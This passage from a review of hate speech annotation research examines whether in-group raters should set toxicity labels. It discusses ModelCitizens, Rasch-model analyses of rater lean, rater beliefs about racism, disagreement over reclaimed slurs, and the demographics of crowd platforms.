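A bigger problem is that the test treated in-group labels as the correct answers, which favored the model trained on those labels. The model trained on out-group labels was marked wrong whenever it correctly predicted an out-group label that differed from the in-group one. Since the two groups disagreed on 27.5% of posts, even a model that matched the out-group raters perfectly would score only about 72.5% on this test. The actual model scored 72.3%. If the test had used out-group labels as the correct answers, the ranking might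 well have reversed.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection on TikTok, acknowledges the same weakness. It scored every classifier against the majority vote of its human raters, which disadvantaged any classifier that drew the boundary of hate speech differently. The study also scored classifiers against soft labels, which record how divided the raters were, and suggests that experts review the disputed comments to separate real errors from effects of the reference labels.

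Both remedies would suit ModelCitizens. A simpler check would be to score all three models against both in-group and out-group labels. If the model trained on in-group labels also predicted outsiders' verdicts nearly as well as the out-group model did, its labels would probably be more consistent or more informative. If it did much worse, each model would merely have learned its own raters' preferences. The check would take little compute, since one full training run took about 30 minutes on two graphics processors.

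Suvarna and colleagues also tested LlamaCitizen on three datasets labeled by other people. Training raised Llama's F1 from 70.1% to 74.2% on ToxiGen posts about groups it hadn't trained on, from 74.3% to 76.0% on a test of Facebook's moderation rules, and from 49.7% to 53.8% on hate speech shown with the comment before it. This is good evidence that the model learned something useful beyond the tastes of the ModelCitizens raters. But the researchers don't report how the models trained on out-group and merged labels did here, so we can't tell from these tests whether in-group labels were responsible.

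### The case for an in-group gold standard

Suvarna and colleagues argue that in-group ratings should be the gold standard for toxicity detection. They point to the significant differences between in-group and outsider ratings, and suggest that in-group labels carry a more reliable signal, which merging the two dilutes. The differences show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't show which group is right. The evidence of dilution is the gap of two posts.

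A better argument rests on the wording of the question. Raters judged how harmful a post was to a particular group, and members of that group can answer partly from their own reactions. An outsider who disagrees with most Muslims about what harms Muslims is probably mistaken. The argument would be weaker for a question like Google's, which asked whether a comment would drive someone out of a discussion, because people from any group might leave.

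But one member's opinion is still a guess about everyone else in the group, and the low alphas suggest that these guesses varied a lot. On the estimate above, a second panel of three in-group raters would match the first on about 77% of posts, and LlamaCitizen matched the first panel on 75.2%. The gold label for a post therefore depends partly on which three people rated it. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that group scores can't capture the range of views within a group, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* makes the same criticism of in-group and out-group comparisons in general.

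The in-group raters were also an uneven sample. The Jewish raters were all white and 90% male, and more than 90% of the raters in the women's pool were Christian. The demographic table contains errors (the shares of men and women among the LGBTQ+ raters add up to 130%), so it is hard to judge how well some pools matched their communities.

The synthetic posts also limit the argument. In-group raters should have their greatest advantage on the language their communities use, such as drag queens' banter or African American English. GPT-3 wrote the ModelCitizens statements in imitation of talk about these groups, so they have no real speaker whose identity or intention an insider might recognize. One statement recommends keeping "them from coming here in the first place". It doesn't mention Asian people, and a rater would know it was about them only because the form named the group. In-group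 and out-group raters gave it opposite labels, but neither had a real conversation to interpret.

UCLA's *Community Grounded Hate Speech Detection* describes the team's earlier plan to have members of minority communities, especially Black communities, write new examples as well as label them, because existing datasets were unrealistic. Such examples would test insiders' knowledge more fairly, though people may write differently for researchers than they do among friends.

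### Work since the dataset's release

The team released the *ModelCitizens* dataset and both classifiers on Hugging Face, where the page shows no updates since August 2025 and few downloads. No 2026 study appears to have re-rated the posts or repeated the comparison of labels. Later work has instead addressed the broader question of when and how to give targeted groups more influence.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* supports recruiting in-group raters from the start. It tested three ways of repairing a hate speech classifier after its labels had been merged, and none made the classifier more accurate on the disputed posts. The paper concludes that the people affected have to be represented when a project collects its labels, since later changes to the model can't make up for their absence. The merged labels in ModelCitizens fit this conclusion. In-group raters cast half the votes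 behind them, and training on them worked about as well as training on in-group labels alone.

Gupta and colleagues propose a model that keeps the groups' views separate and leaves the weighting until later. They give two reasons for sometimes giving a targeted group's views priority: its members may understand the content better, and they have more to lose from a wrong decision. Either reason could apply to some posts and not others, so a fixed gold standard is too rigid for this purpose.

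Gupta and colleagues' model predicts how a given group of raters would label a post about a given target group. It adds the outputs of 16 components, one for each of the eight rater groups and one for each of the eight target groups. A separate component for each pairing would require 64, and some pairings supply only about 1% of the data. Each rater group's component also receives information about the target, so the model can still learn that Black raters, for example, judge posts about Black people differently from posts about others. A second version also models disagreement within each group. The method requires only each rater's group membership, not the detailed survey answers that Fleisig and colleagues used.

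The operator then chooses how much each group's prediction counts. Suppose the model predicts a 0.8 chance that in-group raters would call a post toxic and a 0.3 chance that outsiders would. Equal weights produce a score of 0.55, while giving the in-group 90% of the weight produces 0.75. A website that removes posts scoring above 0.7 would keep the post in the first case and remove it in the second. Gupta and colleagues report better predictions for individual groups on two toxicity datasets other than ModelCitizens. Better predictions don't determine what the weights should be, but the operator can change the weights without collecting new labels or retraining the model.

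## Do raters judge attacks on their own group more severely?

In ModelCitizens, outsiders often saw harm that members of the targeted group did not. In a large hate speech corpus, Sachdeva and colleagues found that raters were more inclined to see hateful features in comments about their own racial group. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Sachdeva and colleagues measured how far raters departed from their own usual rating habits, while ModelCitizens compared group members directly with outsiders.

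### A crowd hired without regard to identity

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) introduced the corpus in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and in August and September 2019 they hired 11,143 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Each worker received $7 for rating 26 comments, which took a median of 49 minutes. The researchers did not select workers by identity but invited them to report their race, religion, politics and other traits. They dropped raters whose answers looked unreliable, and Sachdeva and colleagues describe the corpus as the work of about 10,000 people.

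Raters first marked which groups a comment targeted. They then answered ten questions, including how disrespectful, insulting or humiliating the comment was, whether it called for violence or genocide, and whether it was hate speech. Most questions had five possible answers, and a higher number always meant a more hateful comment.

The graded questions can reveal differences that a yes-or-no label hides. One commenter argued that women don't need to be funny because they can get sex without it. Women rated the comment significantly more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups agreed that it was not hate speech.

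### Separating the comment from the rater

A high rating can come from a very hateful comment, from a question that is easy to say yes to, or from a rater who is quick to see hate. The many-facet Rasch model estimates these influences separately:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that a rater picks answer k, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability that they pick the next milder answer. θ is the comment's hatefulness, and δ is the question's difficulty, which is higher for the question about genocide than for the one about disrespect because fewer comments are that extreme. The last term, τₖ, accounts for some answers being rarer than others.

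Confusingly, a rater with high severity (α) rarely calls comments hateful. The model is common in exam marking, where a severe examiner rarely gives high marks, and in this corpus a high mark means "hateful". The rater's sensitivity is −α.

Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1.5, the question has a difficulty of 0.5, and the answer has a τ of 0.1. For a rater with a severity of 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers are e^0.5, or 1.65, a probability of 62%. For a rater with a severity of −0.4, the probability is 79%.

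The model can compare two raters only if a chain of shared comments connects them, so six of each rater's 26 comments came from a common reference set. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports that this set has 70 comments, each with more than 200 ratings.

Kennedy and colleagues designed the system to give each comment a score that doesn't depend on who rated it. If the Black raters in a mixed crowd were stricter about everything, the model would attribute this to the raters and remove it from the comments' scores. This helps build a single scale, but it removes some of what a specialized pool is supposed to contribute.

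### Each rater's lean

Sachdeva and colleagues wanted to know whether a rater's severity changes with the target. They fitted the model once to 19,686 ratings of comments about Black people and once to 7,333 ratings of comments about white people, keeping the difficulty of the questions fixed so that the two scales matched. A rater's "lean" is the difference between the two severities:

lean = α(comments about white people) − α(comments about Black people)

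A positive lean means that the rater sets a lower bar for hatefulness when the target is Black.

The median lean was 0.35 among Black raters and −0.03 among white raters, a statistically significant difference. The typical Black rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighboring ratings were 1.42 times (e^0.35) as large when the target was Black rather than white. For the typical white rater, the factor was 0.97. If a typical Black rater would choose the higher rating half the time for a comment about white people, they would choose it 59% of the time for an equally hateful comment about Black people. A typical white rater starting from the same point would choose it 49% of the time.

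The figure for white raters is not evidence that they were neutral. Severity can only be measured relative to a reference point, usually the average rater, because adding the same amount to every comment's hatefulness and every rater's severity leaves the model's predictions unchanged. About three quarters of these raters were white, so they largely determined that average, and their median was bound to fall near it.

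Race was not the only trait that predicted lean:

| Trait | Raters who leaned further toward comments about Black people | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | Liberals, compared with conservatives | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Race | Black raters, compared with white raters | 0.00013 |
| Religion | Nonreligious raters, compared with Christians | 0.00024 |
| Gender | Women, compared with men | 0.0047 |
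| Sexual orientation | Queer raters, compared with straight raters | 0.0059 |

Sachdeva and colleagues report that race had the largest effect, while income and education made no significant difference. The p-value for ideology is tiny partly because the ideology groups were larger than the group of Black raters, who made up only about 9% of the total. Black raters were only slightly more likely than others to be liberal, nonreligious, female or queer, so these traits probably don't explain the result for race. The researchers did not test this by putting all the traits into one model.

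Both Black and white raters varied widely in how they leaned, and some in each group judged comments about the other group more severely. In a second analysis, Sachdeva and colleagues used a single model to estimate an adjustment for each rater and target. For most raters, the adjustment was not significantly different from zero, even at a generous significance threshold of 0.10.

This is weak evidence that most raters treat the two targets alike, because there was little data on each rater. The leans cover 4,276 raters, who rated at most 1.7 comments about white people each on average. Ten answers per comment help less than they seem to, because someone who misreads a comment will probably get several wrong in the same direction. Much of the spread may therefore be noise. A company could not use leans from so few comments to pick out individual raters.

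### Estimates for eight racial groups

For the most direct test, Sachdeva and colleagues added a term to the model for every combination of rater's race and target's race. With eight groups on each side, they estimated 64 terms from 55,603 ratings. The eight own-group terms show that raters in most groups gave higher ratings when a comment targeted their own racial group. The odds ratios appear only on a chart whose axis ends at 1.6, so none is very large, but the text gives p-values for the significant ones.

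The table below combines these with counts from *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed the public version of the corpus. The third column is a rough estimate that assumes each group of raters saw a proportional share of the comments about every target.

| Raters' race | Raters | Ratings of comments about their own group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
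| White | 6,373 | 7,300 | 0.0001 |
| Black | 791 | 2,100 | 0.0007 |
| Latino | 560 | 550 | Not significant |
| Asian | 552 | 450 | 0.022 |
| Middle Eastern | 51 | 55 | 0.021 |
| Native American | 154 | 50 | Not significant |
| Pacific Islander | 28 | 8 | Not significant |

The eighth group, "Other", was not significant either. With eight tests, a cautious threshold is 0.05/8, or about 0.006, and only the p-values for white and Black raters fall below it. The result for Middle Eastern raters is based on a few dozen ratings. Latino raters supplied more data than Asian raters but showed no clear effect, which fits the weak differences between Latino raters and outsiders in ModelCitizens.

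The result for white raters complicates the idea that own-group sensitivity comes from being a target of discrimination. But it may arise partly because these terms measure each group's ratings relative to those of other groups. Black and Latino raters were slightly less sensitive to comments about white people, which makes white raters look more sensitive.

Sachdeva and colleagues welcome sensitivity when it protects marginalized groups and reject it when it reinforces white supremacy or "white fragility". This moral judgment doesn't come from their model, which describes white and Black raters' sensitivity in the same way. They would prefer to work with majority raters, where needed, to bring their sensitivity closer to that of minority raters. They don't conclude that companies should assign minority raters to comments about their own groups.

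### A lean is not a level

None of these methods shows whether Black raters call more anti-Black comments hateful than white raters do, because the lean subtracts one of a rater's severities from the other, and the other two methods adjust for each rater's general severity. Suppose Black raters were 0.5 less severe than white raters on comments about white people, but only 0.15 less severe on comments about Black people. Their lean would be 0.35 relative to white raters, yet they would give lower ratings than white raters to both kinds of comment.

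A company considering a specialized pool needs to know how severe the pool's ratings will be, because its classifier will learn directly from them. Sachdeva and colleagues did not report the average severity of each racial group's ratings, which would have shown how the groups differ. They do give the raw ratings for one comment, a crude insult to a Black woman that mentioned her race. Black raters found it more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white raters did, though the two groups agreed about how violent it was. The researchers chose this comment as an illustration, so it can't be treated as representative of the thousands of others.

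Giorgi and colleagues reanalyzed 135,556 labels from the same corpus, so their results are not independent evidence. They used only the question about hate speech, which raters could answer yes, no or unclear, and compared rating levels between people who had a given trait and everyone else who rated the same comment.

Their measure of "intensity" counts the pairs in which the two people disagreed. If h is the number of pairs in which the person with the trait gave the harsher label, and l the number in which that person gave the more lenient one, then

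intensity = (h − l) / (h + l)

It runs from −1, where people with the trait are always more lenient, to 1, where they are always harsher. "Prevalence" is the share of all pairs that disagreed.

For 29 traits, Giorgi and colleagues compared how raters with and without the trait judged comments about people who have it. The two groups differed significantly on 17 traits. Raters with the trait were harsher on 11 of these and more lenient on six. If each direction were equally likely, they would be harsher on at least 11 of the 17 about one time in six. In most cases intensity was within 0.25 of zero, so the harsher group gave the more severe rating in no more than 63% of disagreements. The strongest differences, with intensity beyond 0.5 in either direction, involved transgender, senior and Mormon raters.

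Sharing the target's identity also did not make a difference more likely. Own-group comparisons were significant in 59% of cases, while the figure for all 1,950 combinations of rater and target traits was 62%. Some of the largest differences were between people of quite different groups:

| Raters | Comments about | Intensity | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender women | Gay people | 0.92 | 0.16 |
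| Transgender women | Lesbians | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Nonbinary people | Straight people | −0.75 | 0.41 |
| Atheists | Visually impaired people | −0.81 | 0.35 |
| Young adults | Visually impaired people | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the two sides disagreed in 16% of pairs, and the transgender woman gave the harsher label in 96% of those. These results may reflect only a few people, because the procedure pairs each rating with every other rating of the same comment. One transgender woman who rated a reference comment would therefore supply hundreds of pairs. Giorgi and colleagues list 4,880 labels for this row, but that is probably the number of pairs. If they were separate ratings, at the average of 17 comments per person, they would require at least 287 transgender women, or more than 3% of the crowd.

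Some broader patterns involve more people. Older raters tended to be harsher than younger ones, whatever the target. Gay raters were among the harsher groups overall, and lesbian raters were among the more lenient. An "LGBTQ" pool like Google's could therefore mix raters who are harsher than outsiders with raters who are more lenient.

Giorgi and colleagues describe harsher ratings as "overestimating" hate, but acknowledge that no correct label exists and that some of these ratings may reflect things outsiders missed. Their results give little reason to expect targeted groups in general to flag more abuse. The tendency Sachdeva and colleagues found could still be real, since a group that is lenient about most comments may be less lenient about those that target it.

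### Beliefs about racism

Liberals of any race tended to lean toward comments about Black people, which suggests that a rater's opinions may matter as much as identity. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking raters about their beliefs as well as their race. In the first of two experiments, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts, five of which were anti-Black. One of these read, "Where is white history month?" The participants then answered questions on subjects such as free speech, the harm of hate speech, and racism. The racism questions included whether discrimination against minorities was still a problem and whether minorities had become too demanding.

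The table shows how each trait correlated with ratings of the anti-Black posts. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Rater's trait | Correlation with "offensive" | Correlation with "racist" |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

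Participants' race predicted how offensive they found the anti-Black posts much less than their racist beliefs did. Racist beliefs on their own account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, and race for about 1%. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants 3.59. The gap is 0.30 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10 given how few participants were Black. Black and white participants did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

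Sap and colleagues tested each trait separately, so they don't say whether race still matters among people with the same beliefs. Their published correlations allow a rough check. Being Black had a correlation of −0.19 with racist beliefs, which had a correlation of −0.51 with offensiveness ratings. If race affected ratings only through those beliefs, its correlation with the ratings should be about 0.10 (−0.19 × −0.51), almost exactly what they found. Race may therefore have added nothing beyond beliefs in this experiment.

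Race could still matter. Someone who has faced discrimination has good reason to believe that it still exists, so experience may affect ratings through beliefs. The comparison also favors beliefs because the scale and the posts overlap. A person who thinks minorities are too demanding is unlikely to be offended by a post that complains about the lack of a white history month, so the scale and the rating measure much the same opinion in that case.

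The second experiment was more like an ordinary labeling project, with 571 posts, 173 raters and six ratings per post. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, but the relationship was weaker. Raters' race had no significant effect on their ratings of any kind of post, though only about 35 of the raters were Black, too few to detect a modest effect.

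Neither experiment found a significant difference between Black and white raters on posts in African American English. This is relevant to Google's study, which recruited African American raters partly for their knowledge of the dialect. In the second experiment, conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Rather than rely on race, recruiters who want fewer false alarms about the dialect would do better to ask raters whether they speak or understand it. Sap and colleagues also suggest asking this.

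Screening raters by their beliefs about racism would get more anti-Black posts labeled as offensive than screening them by race. In the ratings that Fleisig and colleagues modeled, the most useful single fact about a rater was also a belief, namely whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. But screening by belief means choosing raters for their politics. The labels would reflect the views of people with approved opinions, and the project could no longer claim to let the targets of abuse decide. Sap and colleagues recommend that researchers measure raters' attitudes and report them with the dataset, which would let users see how attitudes affect the labels without excluding any raters.

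Asking about each targeted group separately would give a more precise measure, because a person can be hostile to one and sympathetic to another. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) asked 857 people how warm and competent they considered each of eight social groups, and used a Rasch model to estimate how readily each person saw hate in texts that mentioned each group.

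Researchers can also group raters by how they label instead of by identity or belief. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people label the same 3,000 comments about immigration. The most lenient rater called 379 of them racist, and the strictest called 1,575 racist. A statistical model sorted the ten raters into two groups, which disagreed mostly about politically charged language.

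### Why outsiders sometimes flag more

Much of the conflict between studies probably comes from differences in the types of text they used. Someone who knows a community well should be better at recognizing both real attacks on it and harmless talk about it. They will rate the attacks more harshly than an outsider would and the harmless talk more leniently, so whether they are harsher on average depends on how much of each the study includes.

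Kennedy and colleagues chose many comments that a program had predicted to be hateful, many that seemed supportive, and few neutral ones, so their sample contained far more attacks than ordinary conversation does. By contrast, half of the ModelCitizens statements were harmless by design, and Google took most of its news comments from those that Perspective did not score as highly toxic. These two samples gave outsiders more chances to react to a harmless mention of a group.

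A single number can't describe a rater whose sensitivity changes with the text. A rater might be 0.6 more sensitive than average to attacks on their group and 0.6 less sensitive than average to harmless remarks about it. In a sample with equal numbers of each, this rater would appear to have average sensitivity. If three quarters of the comments were attacks, the same rater would appear 0.3 more sensitive than average. Sachdeva and colleagues could test for this by letting the own-group effect vary with a comment's hatefulness. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), a later analysis of comments about people of color in the same corpus, similarly treats differences linked to raters' race as differences in which features of a text go with higher ratings, not as fixed traits of racial groups.

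The ModelCitizens results for posts about Black people fit this explanation. Outsiders tended to amplify harm, but this reversed once raters saw a conversation, which was often hostile. The results for posts about Asian people fit less well, because outsiders missed harm mainly in statements shown without a conversation. Many Americans may see a stereotype about kung fu films as harmless or even friendly, so the kind of insult matters as well as how hostile the text is.

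The size of the gap a study finds also depends on the texts it uses. *Activating the Annotator* used posts that contained no slurs or open threats and that an unfamiliar reader would take for a policy concern or a factual claim. The study describes its effects as an upper bound for ordinary collections, because it chose posts on which raters' background was most likely to matter.

The wording of the question may contribute too. In ModelCitizens, outsiders judged harm to someone else's group, which may have made some of them cautious. Kennedy and colleagues asked about particular features, such as insult and humiliation, and gave their raters information about known slurs. That information should have narrowed the knowledge gap between insiders and outsiders, so the remaining differences probably had more to do with where people set the threshold, as in the Brexit study.

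Finally, the studies recruited different people. Waseem's activists had thought about racism and sexism far more than most members of the targeted groups, and they may have defined "hate speech" more narrowly than the crowd did. Google's screening test probably made its pools more alike. ModelCitizens chose people because of their identity and named the targeted group on the form, which could have encouraged them to answer on the group's behalf. The workers in the Kennedy corpus had no such role, though they had to name the target before rating a comment.

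To separate these explanations, a study would need raw ratings from insiders and outsiders who answered the same question about the same texts. It would also have to analyze attacks, harmless mentions and talk among group members separately. Someone would first have to sort the texts into those categories, and that requires the same judgment that insiders and outsiders disagree on.

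## Whom a pool represents: reclaimed slurs and disagreement inside targeted groups

Members of a targeted group also disagree with each other about what is harmless, especially when a post contains a reclaimed slur, an insult for the group that some members use among themselves without hostile intent. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April 2026, Christina Chance and colleagues asked Black people, LGBTQ people and women to judge posts containing such words. Chance had also worked on ModelCitizens, which treated the in-group label as correct.

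### The same words from two speakers

A sentence containing a reclaimed slur can be friendly from one writer and abusive from another, but raters usually see only the sentence. Chance and colleagues therefore asked raters to judge each post twice, first supposing that the writer belonged to the targeted group, then that the writer did not. Each time, raters said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech.

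Black raters judged posts containing the n-word, LGBTQ raters judged posts containing the f-word (here the slur for gay men), and women judged posts containing the b-word. The researchers gathered about 12,000 posts from X and added examples from older datasets, including data from Google's specialized pools. For each word, they then chose 100 posts that the classifier Detoxify had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic.

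| Word | Raters | "Report", if the writer is in the group | "Report", if the writer is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 6 | 29% | 56% |
| B-word | 9 | 41% | 56% |
| N-word | 6 | 24% | 54% |

For all three words, most answers were against reporting an insider and in favor of reporting an outsider. If a labeling project doesn't tell raters who the writer is, its labels will depend on whom they imagine. A classifier could be trained to predict the writer's identity, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance.

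Information about the writer may help raters agree. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,983 posts containing terms for LGBTQ people, many of them slurs. Five native speakers judged whether each post used the terms in a reclaimed way, and the researchers tried to balance the raters by gender and LGBTQ identity. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. Only the Italian and Spanish posts came with the writers' profiles. However, the languages also had different raters and sources, so the profiles may not explain the gap.

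Ferrando and colleagues used the majority's answer as the final label, which sometimes gave odd results. One English writer claimed to use a slur for trans people only when working on cars, because trans people were "too fabulous" for an abbreviation. The dataset labels this use as reclaimed, although nothing in the post suggests that the writer is trans.

### How far members of one group agreed

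Chance and colleagues recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for people in AI research. Fifty-four people completed the screening form and 21 finished the task. The raters received no training, and the instructions told them to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a community. The table above follows the paper's tables, although one sentence in the paper reverses the f-word and b-word numbers.

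The next table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the main questions.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur directed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the writer is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the writer is outside the group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

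The first question distinguished "pride" reclamation, which turns a slur into an acceptable name for the group, from "insular" reclamation, in which members use the slur with each other to express friendship but it remains unacceptable elsewhere. Raters agreed unanimously on only 3–7% of posts, and almost always on the answer "neither".

The −0.06 for the n-word means that raters agreed slightly less than expected by chance. This could happen if some raters wanted to report nearly every outsider who used the word and others almost none, regardless of the post's content. The average of 54% in favor of reporting would then match no rater's view, and a post's label would depend mostly on who rated it.

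In one case, two women in the group disagreed about a post because only one of them recognized an allusion. The post said "B\*tches want a lemonade moment so bad", followed by a row of laughing faces. *Lemonade* is a Beyoncé album about a husband's infidelity, so the post may be mocking people who want to make a triumph of their own heartbreak. When a rater discussed the post with the researchers, they found that the two women had given its context opposite labels. One had thought of Beyoncé, and the other had found the post nonsensical. Being a woman doesn't ensure that a rater will understand the allusion. A consensus meeting could have quickly explained it, though the two might still have disagreed about whether the joke insulted women.

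The study had no raters from outside the groups, so its results don't show that members of a group agree less than other people do. Its design also probably lowered agreement. The raters had no training, gave personal answers and knew nothing about the writers, and some spoke English as a second language. But all of them came from AI networks, which should have made them more alike in education than a random sample of their groups. Shared experience doesn't guarantee agreement either. In a study of tweets cited by Dutta and colleagues, agreement among raters who had been harassed online was only 0.25 on a similar scale (Fleiss' kappa).

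A much larger survey found the same kind of division. Pew Research Center's *How Americans see the state of race relations* reports that in early 2019, Black women and older Black adults were more likely than other Black adults to say that a Black person should never use the n-word. Half of Black adults over 50 and 43% of Black women said this, according to Courthouse News. Black adults agreed more about white people's use of the word, which 71% called never acceptable in the Pew survey. Google's African American pool had an age limit of 35, so it included nobody from the older group.

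Individuals can have mixed feelings about a reclaimed slur too. *Implicit attitudes evoked by a singular American slur* reports experiments in which even Black Americans who used the reclaimed form of the n-word had more negative automatic associations with it than with the word "Black".

### What predicted a decision to report

Chance and colleagues trained a model made of decision trees to predict the reporting decisions, and counted how often it used each feature. It used the writer's supposed identity most, which is unsurprising because the researchers had entered every post twice, changing only that feature. Other prominent features were whether the rater considered the post derogatory and whether the writer aimed the slur at themselves. These counts don't show the size or direction of each effect.

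A second analysis looked at when a rater's decision changed with the writer's identity. For the f-word, a change was 42 percentage points more likely if the rater saw the word as an expression of pride than if they saw no reclamation. The figure was 17 points for the b-word and 12 for the n-word. Compared with posts that discussed the group's identity, quotation made a change 56 points more likely for the n-word but 14 points less likely for the b-word. A moderation rule that suits one slur may therefore fail on another. These results are not statistically significant according to the paper's text, but many are marked as significant in its table. With six to nine raters per word, they are best treated as describing only these raters.

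The researchers also compared Perspective's identity-attack scores with the share of raters who would report each post. The table gives the average distance between the two.

| Supposed writer | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Outside the group | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective generally scores posts as if an outsider had written them. Perspective gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40, while Black raters would have reported a Black writer for using it only 24% of the time. This is good evidence of a problem for Black users. One of the largest gaps was for a post that complained, "this n\*gga DOUBLED DOWN????"

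Perspective could come within 0.14 of the raters on average without being able to tell one post from another. The raters agreed so little about which outsiders' posts to report that the share in favor probably stayed fairly close to 54% from post to post. By a rough estimate, a program that scored every post 0.54 would also have been about 0.14 away on average.

### Why an in-group average can mislead

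Suppose 60% of a group finds a post harmful. A panel of three randomly chosen members will match the group's majority if at least two of them find the post harmful, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Suvarna and colleagues used three in-group raters per post. A panel of that size would mislabel about a third of such posts, even by the standard of the group's own majority.

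| Panel size | Matches the majority if the group splits 60–40 | Matches the majority if it splits 80–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 94% |
| 11 | 75% | 99% |
| 21 | 83% | Over 99% |
| 41 | 90% | Over 99% |

Small panels work well when a group mostly agrees but badly on divisive posts, which are the posts a project is most likely to want specialized raters for. If the group splits 60 to 40 on a post, even a panel that matches the majority produces a label that the other 40% would reject.

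An average can also present one subgroup's opinion as the whole group's. Chance and colleagues interviewed a trans person who didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. An LGBTQ pool would count this person as an insider, although they considered themselves an outsider to that word. In one large set of toxicity ratings, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found the strongest polarization among transgender raters, although there were few of them. In a small LGBTQ panel, other members would usually outvote transgender raters.

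The word "queer" raises a similar problem. Identiversity's *Who identifies as queer?* describes a study in which only about 6% of American sexual-minority adults identified as queer, and 83% of those had been assigned female at birth. At that rate, five randomly chosen sexual-minority adults would include someone who identifies as queer only about 27% of the time. People who don't call themselves queer may still be comfortable with the word, but a pool of mostly gay men could easily judge it differently from a pool of mostly young women.

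### Who joins a crowd platform

A pool can fail to represent people in two ways. Its raters may not be representative of their group, or they may be representative while a website applies their judgments to users who disagree. Better sampling can fix only the first problem. Fleisig and colleagues argue for deferring to the people most affected, but that is a claim about who should decide, and it would need defending even if the sample were perfect.

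Crowd platforms make the first problem hard to avoid because people choose to join them. Pew Research Center (2022) recruits its survey panel by phone or mail, so nearly every Black adult in the United States has a chance of selection. Prolific, which supplied the ModelCitizens raters, gets new members mainly by word of mouth, according to *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women*. Prolific originally advertised through social media, flyers on university campuses and payments for referring friends.

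Amazon Mechanical Turk, the other main source of raters, also skews toward educated people in early middle age. Of the 400 workers surveyed for *Mintaka* (2022), a dataset of trivia-style questions, 72% were aged 25 to 44 and 2% were under 25. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), 61% of about 600 American workers had at least a four-year degree, compared with roughly a third of American adults. Of them, 47% were Democrats and 22.5% were Republicans, and fewer than 6% called themselves very conservative. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found a smaller gap between the parties among 200 workers, 46% to 28%.

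These figures cover crowd workers as a whole, so they don't show that Black or gay crowd workers differ from other Black or gay people in the same ways. But in the studies of the Kennedy corpus, older raters and liberals tended to label differently from other raters, so a shortage of older or conservative members could also change a specialized pool's labels.

Where workers live also limits who can be recruited. In 2018, *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* reported that Americans and Indians made up over 80% of Mechanical Turk's workers. A company that wants labels from gay Kenyans or Muslim women in France can't expect to find many on the platform.

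Platforms' own tools only partly correct this. *Prosociality and health* reports that Prolific's "representative sample" matches the population by age, sex and ethnicity. The sample's education and politics can still differ from the population's. In the loneliness study, a British sample was matched on age and gender, but 289 of its 498 people were graduates.

Chance and colleagues' raters were an even narrower group because they came from professional AI networks. The researchers say they weren't seeking a representative sample. They also screened out anyone uncomfortable with the task. That was the decent thing to do, but it probably removed some of the people the slurs hurt most, and the remaining raters may have been less inclined to report posts.

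### Raters who belong to two groups

Most projects with several pools assign each person to one of them. Google did this and capped the overlap between its pools. Chance and colleagues let people choose but told those who belonged to several groups to pick a single word. A Black lesbian, for example, could judge only one of the n-word, the f-word and the b-word.

This makes differences between pools easier to interpret, but it can leave out the people best placed to judge an attack on two groups at once. Under Goyal and colleagues' limits, a panel of five African American raters would include someone who was also LGBTQ at most 30% of the time.

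A single post can also involve more than one targeted group. Of the 300 posts in the reclaimed-slur study, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs. One woman rating posts with the b-word was uncomfortable judging those that also insulted groups she didn't belong to, and about 12% of the answers for that word were missing.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a way to test whether a category such as "Asian" or "Asian women" contains people who judge alike. Their group association index is

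index = agreement among the group's members / agreement between members and everyone else

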